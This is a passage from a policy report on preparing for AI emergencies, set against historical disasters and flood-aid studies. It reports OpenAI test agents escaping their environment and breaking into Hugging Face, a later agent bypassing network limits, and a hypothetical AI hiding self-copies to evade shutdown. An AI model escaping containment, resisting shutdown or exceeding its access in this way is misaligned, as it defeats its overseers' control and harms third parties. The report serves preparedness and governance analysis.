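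Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The documents support the complaint, since OpenAI caused most of the delay. However, the government added more than a week, even though the agency's security center operated around the clock. A named contact on each side could have removed much of that delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, so the slow response may have done little damage this time.

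Australia has used the incident to prepare for others. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### How far companies used the warning

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies. METR urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

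OpenAI published far more than the law required, but under pressure. Delangue asked the company to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defense, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. On July 24, as AI executives demanded more information, OpenAI promised a technical report.

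OpenAI also commissioned an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between July 7 and 13. This excluded the alerts of May, June and July 5, and the days when OpenAI failed to recognize its own agents. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of these events, which matter most for readiness.

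OpenAI's response delayed its model development. In late July it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In August it also slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had released the model, as GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

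Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that the escapes were a wake-up call, but that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down voluntarily. The payoff model of an AI race supports the employee's view, because one company's pause does not change what its rivals gain by continuing.

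OpenAI announced new security and monitoring measures for its test environments on August 18. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident exposed a gap in its network restrictions. Kahn reported that the company paused training again and stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems.

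The second escape reflects worse on OpenAI's technical fixes than on its new response procedures. The known harm was slight, and the company published a report within five days, whereas it had taken 83 days to notify Australia. Staff also had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then test the system again by attacking it before restarting, a condition OpenAI did not have on July 7. But OpenAI may not have found everything. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn's article appeared.

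## Emergency plans and powers for the next AI incident

After July 2026, OpenAI wrote rules for stopping its own tests. But a company cannot order a competitor to stop or force a cloud provider to cut off a server. Those steps need a government, and in December 2026 most of the detailed plans for them existed only in research papers or in bills that Congress had not passed. China has emergency guidelines for generative AI, and some other governments have plans that cover AI. The United States has forced two AI models offline, but it used an export law because it had no law written for the purpose.

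### Research plans for a loss of control

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They wrote a scenario for each, listed how officials might notice and respond, and looked for gaps. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company lets a new model automate its research, and a few employees become alarmed. They could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

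Wasil's team made ten recommendations. To detect trouble sooner, they proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors stationed inside AI companies, as in the nuclear industry. Under their proposals, a new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The government would write a plan for each scenario, with triggers for activating it, hold regular drills, and settle which agency was responsible for what.

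In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organization, studied loss of control specifically. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), one RAND report defined it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the same report as a framework for preparing organizations and coordinating the many parties involved. A second RAND report outlines the institutions a response would need, and a third examines drastic technical options, such as shutting down the internet or releasing an AI system to hunt the escaped one.

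According to Gruetzemacher, such plans generally have four stages: detection, verification, response and recovery. During the response, responders first contain the AI system by cutting it off from the data centers, networks or power it needs, then neutralize it so that it cannot return.

Gruetzemacher's own plan covers catastrophes in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response will help, so the useful work, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls, has to be done beforehand. If it is extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is, responders should take escalating measures, each authorized at a higher level than the last and kept in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. For an accident, such as a chain reaction among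 interacting AI agents, they should rely on circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange.

| Class | Disruption that containment may cause | If the AI system resists | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little, and no more than one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
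| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, joint action with other countries | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The July break-in was at most a Class 0 event, since OpenAI could stop its agents without outside help. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", their term for an event too small and easily contained to count as a national emergency. Warning shots do limited harm by definition, so they fall at the bottom of these scales, where the plans require the least. A plan for warning shots would also need to specify who investigates a Class 0 event and what must change before the developer resumes.

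Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan and argues that the response should work even if both function poorly. But detection and verification were the main problem in July. OpenAI's staff had seen alerts without recognizing what they meant, and a containment measure has no effect until a person or an automatic trigger starts it.

Neutralizing the threat is relevant to small incidents too. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift the restrictions too early, they recreate the conditions that led to the emergency. For example, an AI system might have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, with a program that restarts it once news reports show restrictions easing. OpenAI made a simpler version of this mistake on July 7, when it resumed testing with agents that were still looking for ways out.

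Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting their supplies of food, water and medicine, so they require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in food supplies, medicines and backup power, so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown in a real emergency. In the cost-loss rule, these investments reduce the cost of acting. They would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.

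### What governments have in place

China has added AI to its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how the authorities applied this system to AI. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend measures for each phase, such as automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

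Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security failures rather than catastrophes. They recommend that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt if-then commitments, which would strengthen prevention and monitoring. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. After a warning shot, officials also need the equivalent of fire escapes, such as a practiced way to suspend a model.

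Around the beginning of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Some US states require companies to report serious incidents. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The department had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents.

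In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Representative Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat, argues that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" in this episode. He says it had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. Lieu was promoting a bill to fix this, but his description fits the pattern of the bank guarantees of 2007 and 2008, when officials who had legal power but no plan acted quickly and bluntly. The episode also shows that the government can act without a new law.

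The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute that tests frontier models, and some of the government's crisis arrangements for cyberattacks could be useful in an AI incident. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted the National Health Service, and some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice did not reach them early enough. The government then centralized its response to cyber crises and recognized cyber risks in its central emergency unit, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. These arrangements would work better against an AI system that attacks hospitals than against one that copies itself and does nothing visible. That matches the early finding by Mengesha and colleagues that existing institutions are better prepared for AI-assisted cyber threats than for loss of control.

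The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, allows a wider comparison. Its writing group, drawn from Chinese institutions, rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to August 31, 2026. The countries include the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan, India and Brazil. The grades are S (the highest), A, B, C and D.

For the indicator on emergency response, the researchers looked for six things: a plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios, a response to an actual AI incident, a review afterward, and records of systems being restored or corrected. To earn an A, a country needed the plan, either an exercise or an actual response, and at least one of the other three. The table gives the share of countries with an A or S on this indicator and on five related ones.

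| Arrangement | Countries with an A or S |
|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks and updating assessments | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Emergency response, coordination, recovery and review | About 40 percent |
| Cross-border alerts, case sharing and joint exercises | Fewer than 30 percent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
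| Controls on deployment, including suspension and withdrawal | About a fifth |

So only nine or ten of the 24 countries had fairly complete emergency arrangements, although about 16 monitored AI risks well. In terms of the first section's time budget, this is like improving detection while neglecting decision and deployment.

The grades warrant some caution. A country that has handled a real incident can earn even an S without ever holding an exercise, while secret plans earn no credit. The researchers assigned no overall country scores, and they warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. High-income countries did better overall, so the results may partly measure wealth, as with the 2019 pandemic index. Nobody has yet checked the results against a serious AI emergency.

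### Agreements that wait for a crisis

Chatham House proposes that governments negotiate and draft treaties and agreements for an international AI crisis now, leaving formal approval until events make it possible. Governments would also agree on red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk they consider unacceptable. An incident that crossed a red line would activate a protocol written for that situation. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could activate an agreed procedure for reporting the threat to other countries.

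Chatham House wants each government to have domestic contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on an AI system and open channels to other governments, subject to court review. A written trigger might have prevented the confusion between President Clinton and the CIA director after the Cole bombing. Chatham House also wants rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries, and private channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

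The institute concludes from the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, yet it led to very little international governance, partly because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

Chatham House's main example of an agreement drafted in advance is weaker evidence, because no sudden crisis made governments willing to adopt it. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016. The draft saved time once governments were willing to agree, but Chatham House acknowledges that using any such draft would still depend on political will at the time. Red lines also work only if someone can establish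 that an AI system has crossed one, and private companies hold most of the evidence.

### Two American bills for emergency orders

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would give federal officials an emergency power designed for AI. Members introduced both on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members.

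The sponsors could move quickly because they had done much of the drafting before the incident became public. In Kingdon's terms, their solutions were ready when the problem got attention. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization Review, 2026) points out that the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft in June and turned its core into their new bill.

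The table is based on the sponsors' summaries, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and on *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency such as a loss of control, or a risk of catastrophic harm | A written finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
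| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Possible orders | Slow down, restrict or shut down an AI system | Suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use |
| Maximum penalty for ignoring an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
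| Main duties before an emergency | Keep a working ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in the House, not law | Introduced in the House, not law |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August Lieu said that his own bill had to pass before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to start again. Both bills got onto the agenda within days because their sponsors had prepared, but preparation was not enough to win the votes to pass them.

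The bills would also give the power to different departments. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's order the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, so Congress could not pass both bills as written. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues had asked for a clearer division of responsibility. If another incident happens before Congress chooses a department, members could spend the first weeks arguing about which bill to use.

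### Whether the orders would have helped in July

Neither bill would clearly have allowed an order during the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could have covered the research prototype mainly responsible. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and Commerce officials would have had to find that such a disaster was imminent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a loss of control can itself justify an order, but Lieu's office describes the bill as a response to deployed models that go rogue, so it may not cover a prototype.

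A shutdown order would also have come too late, since OpenAI stopped the tests the day it recognized the agents as its own, a week after the break-in ended. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to maintain a working shutdown might have helped more than the power to order one, because OpenAI was still finding versions of the models to shut down nine days later.

Lieu cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring AI companies to have this ability, but the result does not show how many voters would want the Department of Homeland Security to use it.

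### Restricting a model before shutting it down

Both bills allow officials to restrict a model without shutting it down. The cost-loss rule shows why this is useful. Let p be the probability of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. Suppose that cutting a model's internet access for a week would cost its users $20 million and prevent 40 percent of the loss, while shutting it down for a week would cost $500 million and prevent 80 percent. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are

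doing nothing = 10,000p

restricting = 20 + 6,000p

shutting down = 500 + 2,000p

Restricting the model is better than doing nothing if p is above 20/4,000, or 0.5 percent. Shutting it down is better than restricting it if p is above 480/4,000, or 12 percent. An official who can only shut the model down should wait until p reaches 500/8,000, or 6.25 percent. With these invented figures, the option to restrict the model lets the official act when p is about one-twelfth as high.

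The FRONTIER Act's trigger could cancel this advantage. If the Secretary of Commerce takes "imminent" to mean that a disaster is more likely than not, even a mild restriction would have to wait until p exceeded 50 percent. A separate, lower trigger for temporary restrictions would fix this, though it would also produce more false alarms. The bill already limits some of the harm from false alarms, since a provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, unless officials made a fresh finding.

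### Limits of a kill switch

A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded or a stolen copy of a closed one. Lieu has said the urgent problem is advanced closed models, which have already hacked other companies. That fairly describes what happened in July, but a government that can give orders only to developers would still need other tools for downloaded or stolen models, such as the draft order to cloud companies described in the first section.

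Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted mandatory reporting but did not endorse the AI Kill Switch Act, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how far such a law's powers extend.

The FRONTIER Act also falls short on response capacity. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill would put a new Under Secretary in charge but provides no money for the office. The bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but would not let officials demand documents or investigate. Only the very largest developers would have to retain independent verification organizations, which would be required to refer a catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Reports from other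 developers might go no further than the Under Secretary, because nobody would have to pass them on.

The bill would also bar states from passing new laws on AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress enacted it and the federal office then failed to get staff or money, states would have less room to make up for it.

### Proposals for a pause or a ban

Some Democrats want to pause the development of advanced AI or ban superintelligence, but neither measure has become law. Unlike an emergency order, either one would apply from a date set in the statute, without an incident to trigger it. Congress would decide once, so the government would not have to recognize a warning in time or lose days while a cabinet secretary weighed the evidence.

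A pause binding every American developer would also change the payoffs in the racing model from the first section, since no domestic competitor could gain by continuing, but it would not bind developers abroad. Legislators would have to define which training runs count as advanced, or decide how to recognize superintelligence before anyone has built it, and inspectors would have to check that companies complied. The pause would cause losses immediately, whether or not a disaster was coming.

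Supporters could still prepare a pause proposal and hold it until an incident made a pause politically possible. They would need to settle those definitions in the text beforehand and include a condition for ending the pause. Otherwise they would probably repeat the US Treasury's experience with its three-page request in September 2008.

### How AI companies plan for "the day after"

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster and its political consequences. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve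 months.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expected Congress to struggle, because members might not understand the technology, the economy had come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and people could already download many open-weight models. The companies' preparations therefore focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives knew that regulation had no chance of passing then, Curi writes, but they wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe.

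An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds exercises in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. OpenAI did not confirm the political aims that Curi describes. Anthropic declined to comment.

Companies have good reasons to take part in this planning, since they know their systems best and would have to carry out many of the orders. But a legislature in a hurry tends to use whatever proposal is ready. After September 11, the Bush administration got several surveillance powers that Congress had previously refused. AI companies could gain a similar advantage if they had the only complete draft. OpenAI has lobbied for both weaker and stronger rules in the past year. Members of Congress can reduce this risk by having their own staff prepare bills and by asking the companies to publish their proposals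 now.

Planning for a public revolt also does little to contain an incident. In the first hours, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious runs would probably help more than briefing Congress.

### Preparing for the wrong incident

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that a shock would lead to good policy even if people had a response ready. His *Against Wake-Up Calls* compares AI policy to the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along its border with Germany. German rhetoric in the early 1930s gave the French a clear warning, and they responded by strengthening defenses suited to the previous war. In 1940 German motorized forces went around the line through the Ardennes.

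Leicht gives several reasons to expect something similar with AI. The first incident to get wide attention may have little to do with the largest dangers, because developers work hardest to prevent those. It could be a deepfake video that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would then turn to experts on that problem, take positions and write laws, and would be less open to new ideas when a more relevant incident occurred. People may also fail to connect an event with AI. After a cyberattack on the power grid, for example, the blackouts come long before the evidence of how the attackers used AI, so governments may regulate power companies' security but not AI models.

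One attack already fits this concern. Curi cites findings by the security firm CrowdStrike that a hacker from China recently stole data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, allegedly with tools based on Chinese models such as DeepSeek. The hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, US officials might have ordered Anthropic to restrict its model, but that would hardly have affected the theft. If a larger attack of this kind came first, the kill switch would do little to stop it.

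The events of July count against another of Leicht's claims, that near misses attract almost no political attention. The break-in injured nobody and did little lasting damage, yet it made international news, and within days members of Congress cited it in support of new legislation. Leicht could reply that no federal law has followed.

Chatham House, which wants options ready in advance, offers an answer to Leicht's Maginot Line objection, although it does not address Leicht by name. It recommends agreements with a fixed core and separate parts that governments can choose to suit the crisis. Its contingency powers, rapid-response teams and contacts between officials could be used for a deepfake panic as well as an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues similarly found that general abilities, such as mobilizing institutions, ranked well under almost every strategy.

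Leicht does not oppose preparation either. He wants advocates to rely less on a shock, get better at tracing harm to AI, and form alliances with groups that might suddenly become influential, such as labor unions. The remaining disagreement is about how specific a prepared policy should be. A general power to restrict AI systems covers more incidents than a narrow one but is easier to abuse.

Between their June draft and the July bill, Obernolte and Trahan cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and extended some duties to developers with little revenue. Laws are much harder to change once Congress has passed them, so Leicht's warning applies most strongly to the first measure adopted after a disaster. This is another reason for legislators to give that measure an expiry date, since the next incident may be of a different kind.

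## What the cases share, and how to test readiness

No serious incident has yet tested the emergency plans for AI, but the earlier cases suggest where those plans might fail. The table compares all six cases. It splits three of them in two because, in each, institutions that faced similar dangers had prepared differently. The time to act is the time between the warning and the event it warned of.

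| Case | Warning and time to act | Prepared options | Response capacity | Threshold | Decision authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, 1985 | Explosion; 63 days | Hazard map, unfinished evacuation plan | Few instruments, unreliable radio link | None | Split between regional and local officials | More than 23,000 dead |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Steam explosions; 74 days | Evacuation zones, drawn up during the crisis | Monitoring network, foreign team | Five alert levels | Clear | 200 to 300 dead |
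| US banks, 2008 | Bear Stearns; 6 months | Outline of four measures | Experienced staff, no finished terms | None | Missing until Congress acted | Capital for banks 28 days after Lehman failed |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Exercise; about 3 years | None for a failing bank | Small team | None | Could guarantee deposits, not take over a bank | Bank run, then five months to nationalize |
| COVID-19, South Korea | MERS; more than 4 years | Emergency approval of tests | Private laboratories, investigators | Expert judgment, used after four cases | New laws | Mass infection delayed by nearly two years |
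| COVID-19, UK | MERS exercise; nearly 4 years | Influenza plan, draft bill | Tracing for a few hundred cases | None for expanding tests | Largely available | Death rate nearly six times South Korea's |
| September 11 | Embassy bombings; 3 years | Military options abroad, none at home | Strong abroad, weak at home | Unwritten | Available but little used at home | Nearly 3,000 dead |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents online; 46 days | No plan for repeated escapes | Monitor not applied to these tests | None | The company's own, but nobody named | Break-in at Hugging Face |
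| AI emergency plans, US | July break-in; unknown | Two bills, several research plans | Little for loss of control | Proposed in the bills | No emergency power written for AI | Not yet known |

### Which missing part did the damage

At Ruiz, the most damaging gap was probably the lack of a threshold for action. Officials had a map that showed mud covering Armero, but they had not agreed on what sign would lead them to send people uphill for the night. The US Treasury in 2008 lacked decision authority because it could not use any of its four options until Congress passed a law. Britain had no prepared option for a failing bank, and in the pandemic it lacked response capacity, especially laboratories and contact tracers. Before September 11, American domestic agencies had legal powers but no list of signs to watch for. OpenAI could stop its own tests at any time but had no rule for when staff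 should do so.

The largest gap in US emergency plans for AI is probably decision authority, because Congress has passed neither bill. If one passes, the threshold may become the weak point, because it could require officials to wait until a catastrophe is almost certain.

Most of these institutions had several gaps, so closing one might have achieved little. A threshold for ordering an evacuation might not have saved Armero on its own, because the order still had to reach households during a storm.

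In each failure, someone had noticed the danger or described the gap beforehand, so ignorance was rarely the main problem. This is partly a selection effect, because the table leaves out disasters that came without warning. Readiness of this kind would have done less to prevent those.

### Where the cases disagree

More time did not reliably produce a better response. The Philippine scientists had 74 days, while British officials had years before both Northern Rock and COVID-19. A distant danger may even be harder to prepare for, because other work seems more urgent every week. Brexit planning displaced pandemic work in this way.

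The cases also differ in how much of the plan was ready beforehand. Pinatubo's hazard map and alert levels did not exist when the volcano became active, and Taiwan created its mask system during the emergency. The US Treasury had a memo five months early but still took weeks to act. Taiwan and the Philippines already had people who could build the missing pieces and officials who could order their use. An institution with skilled staff and legal powers but an unfinished plan therefore seems better prepared than one with a plan but not the powers to carry it out.

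The Pinatubo case supports written thresholds, whereas South Korea's disease agency prefers expert judgment to a fixed number of cases. A plan can combine the two by having a written threshold trigger small first steps automatically and then letting experts decide on larger ones.

The lessons of these cases are hardest to reconcile on emergency powers. The lack of them delayed the response to the 2008 bank failures, which taken alone is a reason to grant broad powers early. But after September 11 Congress granted powers so fast that some went far beyond the problem, and a legislature that learned only from the Patriot Act would refuse to grant them. Narrow triggers and expiry dates are a compromise, but they can fail too, as when three surveillance powers lapsed by accident in 2020.

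### Five conditions for an international response

Some AI governance researchers argue that a warning leads to international agreement only if five conditions already hold. An institution must be able to bring countries together, the cause of the harm must be clear, the harm must cross borders, governments' interests must align, and a solution must be available. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 fits this claim well. Fallout from one Soviet reactor spread across Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had members from both sides of the Cold War and experts who could draft treaties. Within five months, countries adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents, one on early notification and one on assistance.

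Most responses in the table were national, so they only partly test the claim. Political alignment and available solutions have the most support. In the spring of 2008, the Treasury had options but not the votes to pass them, whereas Congress had both after September 11 and finished the Patriot Act in 45 days. Institutions seem to help but not to be enough on their own. Colombia had no volcano service, but Britain had long-established bodies for banking and public health.

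Clear attribution and cross-border harm explain less. The cause of the run on Northern Rock was clear, yet the government took five months to settle the bank's future. South Korea expanded testing without knowing where the coronavirus came from. The Philippines evacuated people from a danger within its borders, while the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and led to very little international governance.

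The five conditions leave out thresholds, response capacity and a named decision-maker. They explain how countries reach agreements, which is a different task from handling an emergency. Five months is fast for a treaty, but twice as long as Pinatubo's warning and more than three times as long as OpenAI's. An agreement will mostly help with later incidents unless governments have drafted it beforehand.

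### Hindsight and missing comparisons

The nine cases in the table cannot show which part of readiness matters most, because the institutions also differed in wealth, geography and luck. Knowing the outcome also makes gaps easier to find in a failure than in a success. Officials at Pinatubo, for example, never held the planned test of their warning network. If the eruption had gone worse, accounts of the disaster would probably mention that omission.

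Nobody can rerun these events with one part changed. Some residents might have left Pinatubo without a warning, and OpenAI's agents might have found another way out after an earlier pause. Researchers who study disaster aid can compare households that received help in time with those that did not, because the same flood hits thousands of them.

### Money before the flood

In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, sent money to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh before most of them were flooded. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of these payments in *The Importance of Being Early?*. The agency had agreed in advance on the triggers, actions and source of money. On July 4 a forecast put the chance of a one-in-five-year flood above 50 percent, and staff began phoning households to check their details. On July 11 the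 water level forecast for the next five days passed 0.85 m above the government's danger level, which triggered the payments.

Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. More than half received it on July 14, on average nine days before the water peaked in their village. In the previous year's flood, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

The researchers could not assign the money at random in an emergency, so they compared 6,803 households chosen for payment with 2,235 that had been left out, mostly in the same villages. The agency had left out households on the same lists because they had no working account with bKash, the only mobile payment company it had a contract with. The groups were similar in age, family size and housing, although the paid group had slightly more schooling. Nobody had recorded their incomes or assets before the flood, so the groups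 may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

Ten to twelve weeks later, children had eaten at least three meals the previous day in about 84 percent of the paid households and 80 percent of the others. Adults' diets did not differ significantly. In a smaller survey five months after the flood, the children's advantage had disappeared, but adults in paid households had a food score about 14 percent higher. This later survey is weaker evidence because it covered different paid households and it is odd that the adults' benefit appeared only then.

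The payments had their largest effect during the flood. In the second survey, 29 percent of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food, and paid households were 62 percent less likely to report this. The earlier working paper, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, had put the reduction at 36 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Paid households were also more likely to move their animals to safety and less likely to lose goats and sheep. The money may have helped partly because people took its arrival as a warning that a serious flood was coming.

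### Early money compared with late money

The 2020 study compared early money with no money. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial to test whether the same help does more good if it comes sooner, which matters more for readiness. They assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive one payment either around the time of a flood or at least a month after its peak. The payment was worth $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

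Before the later group was paid, the early group was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. These differences disappeared once both groups had been paid. Christian and colleagues count this as an overall gain, because the early group was better off for some weeks and no worse off afterwards. But early payment had no lasting effect on savings, assets or earnings.

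The Nepalese payments began only after the water had peaked, so half of the trial tested fast relief rather than action before a disaster. Because the researchers had also chosen every recipient in advance, they could not measure the cost of paying people the flood then missed, which is the main risk of acting on a forecast.

Early help seems to have more lasting effects when people can use it to do something they couldn't do later. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reviews the trials for the aid organization Mercy Corps. In northeast Nigeria, households that received $400 before severe floods ate no better than those paid afterwards, but they reinforced their shelters and protected their belongings. In Mongolia, early payments helped poorer herders avoid large losses of animals in an extreme winter. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 before a drought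 reduced livestock losses in the short term, while three monthly payments of $70 did not. In Niger, where a drought developed slowly alongside other problems, early payments improved diets but protected livelihoods no better than later aid.

Humphrey and Kurtz conclude that early aid protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the help is large enough for the task, and people have a clear moment to act. They acknowledge that no trial was designed to test this explanation. If it also applies to AI, the measures most worth preparing are those that lose their value after the first hours, such as cutting off an agent before it copies itself. Starting an investigation a day late would do much less harm.

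Plans cost money even when nobody uses them. In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months registering 1,300 households and watching drought and flood forecasts, which never met the threshold for payment. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) puts the cost at about $112,000, or $86 per household. If the team repeated all the work each time and the trigger were met one time in four, preparation would cost about $345 per household for each payment. Reusing the lists and contacts would greatly reduce that cost, so a plan that responders can keep up to date is a much better investment than one they have to rebuild.

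Waiting can do far more harm. Labeille and Kirby recall that forecasters warned of hunger in Somalia for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Most of the international response came after the declaration, and nearly 260,000 people died.

### Why governments prepare too little

Elected governments may have little to gain from readiness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Even relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals,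 not when it paid for work such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1 percent increase over two presidential terms was followed by 0.105 percent less disaster damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per term, and preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million. So

damage prevented = 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

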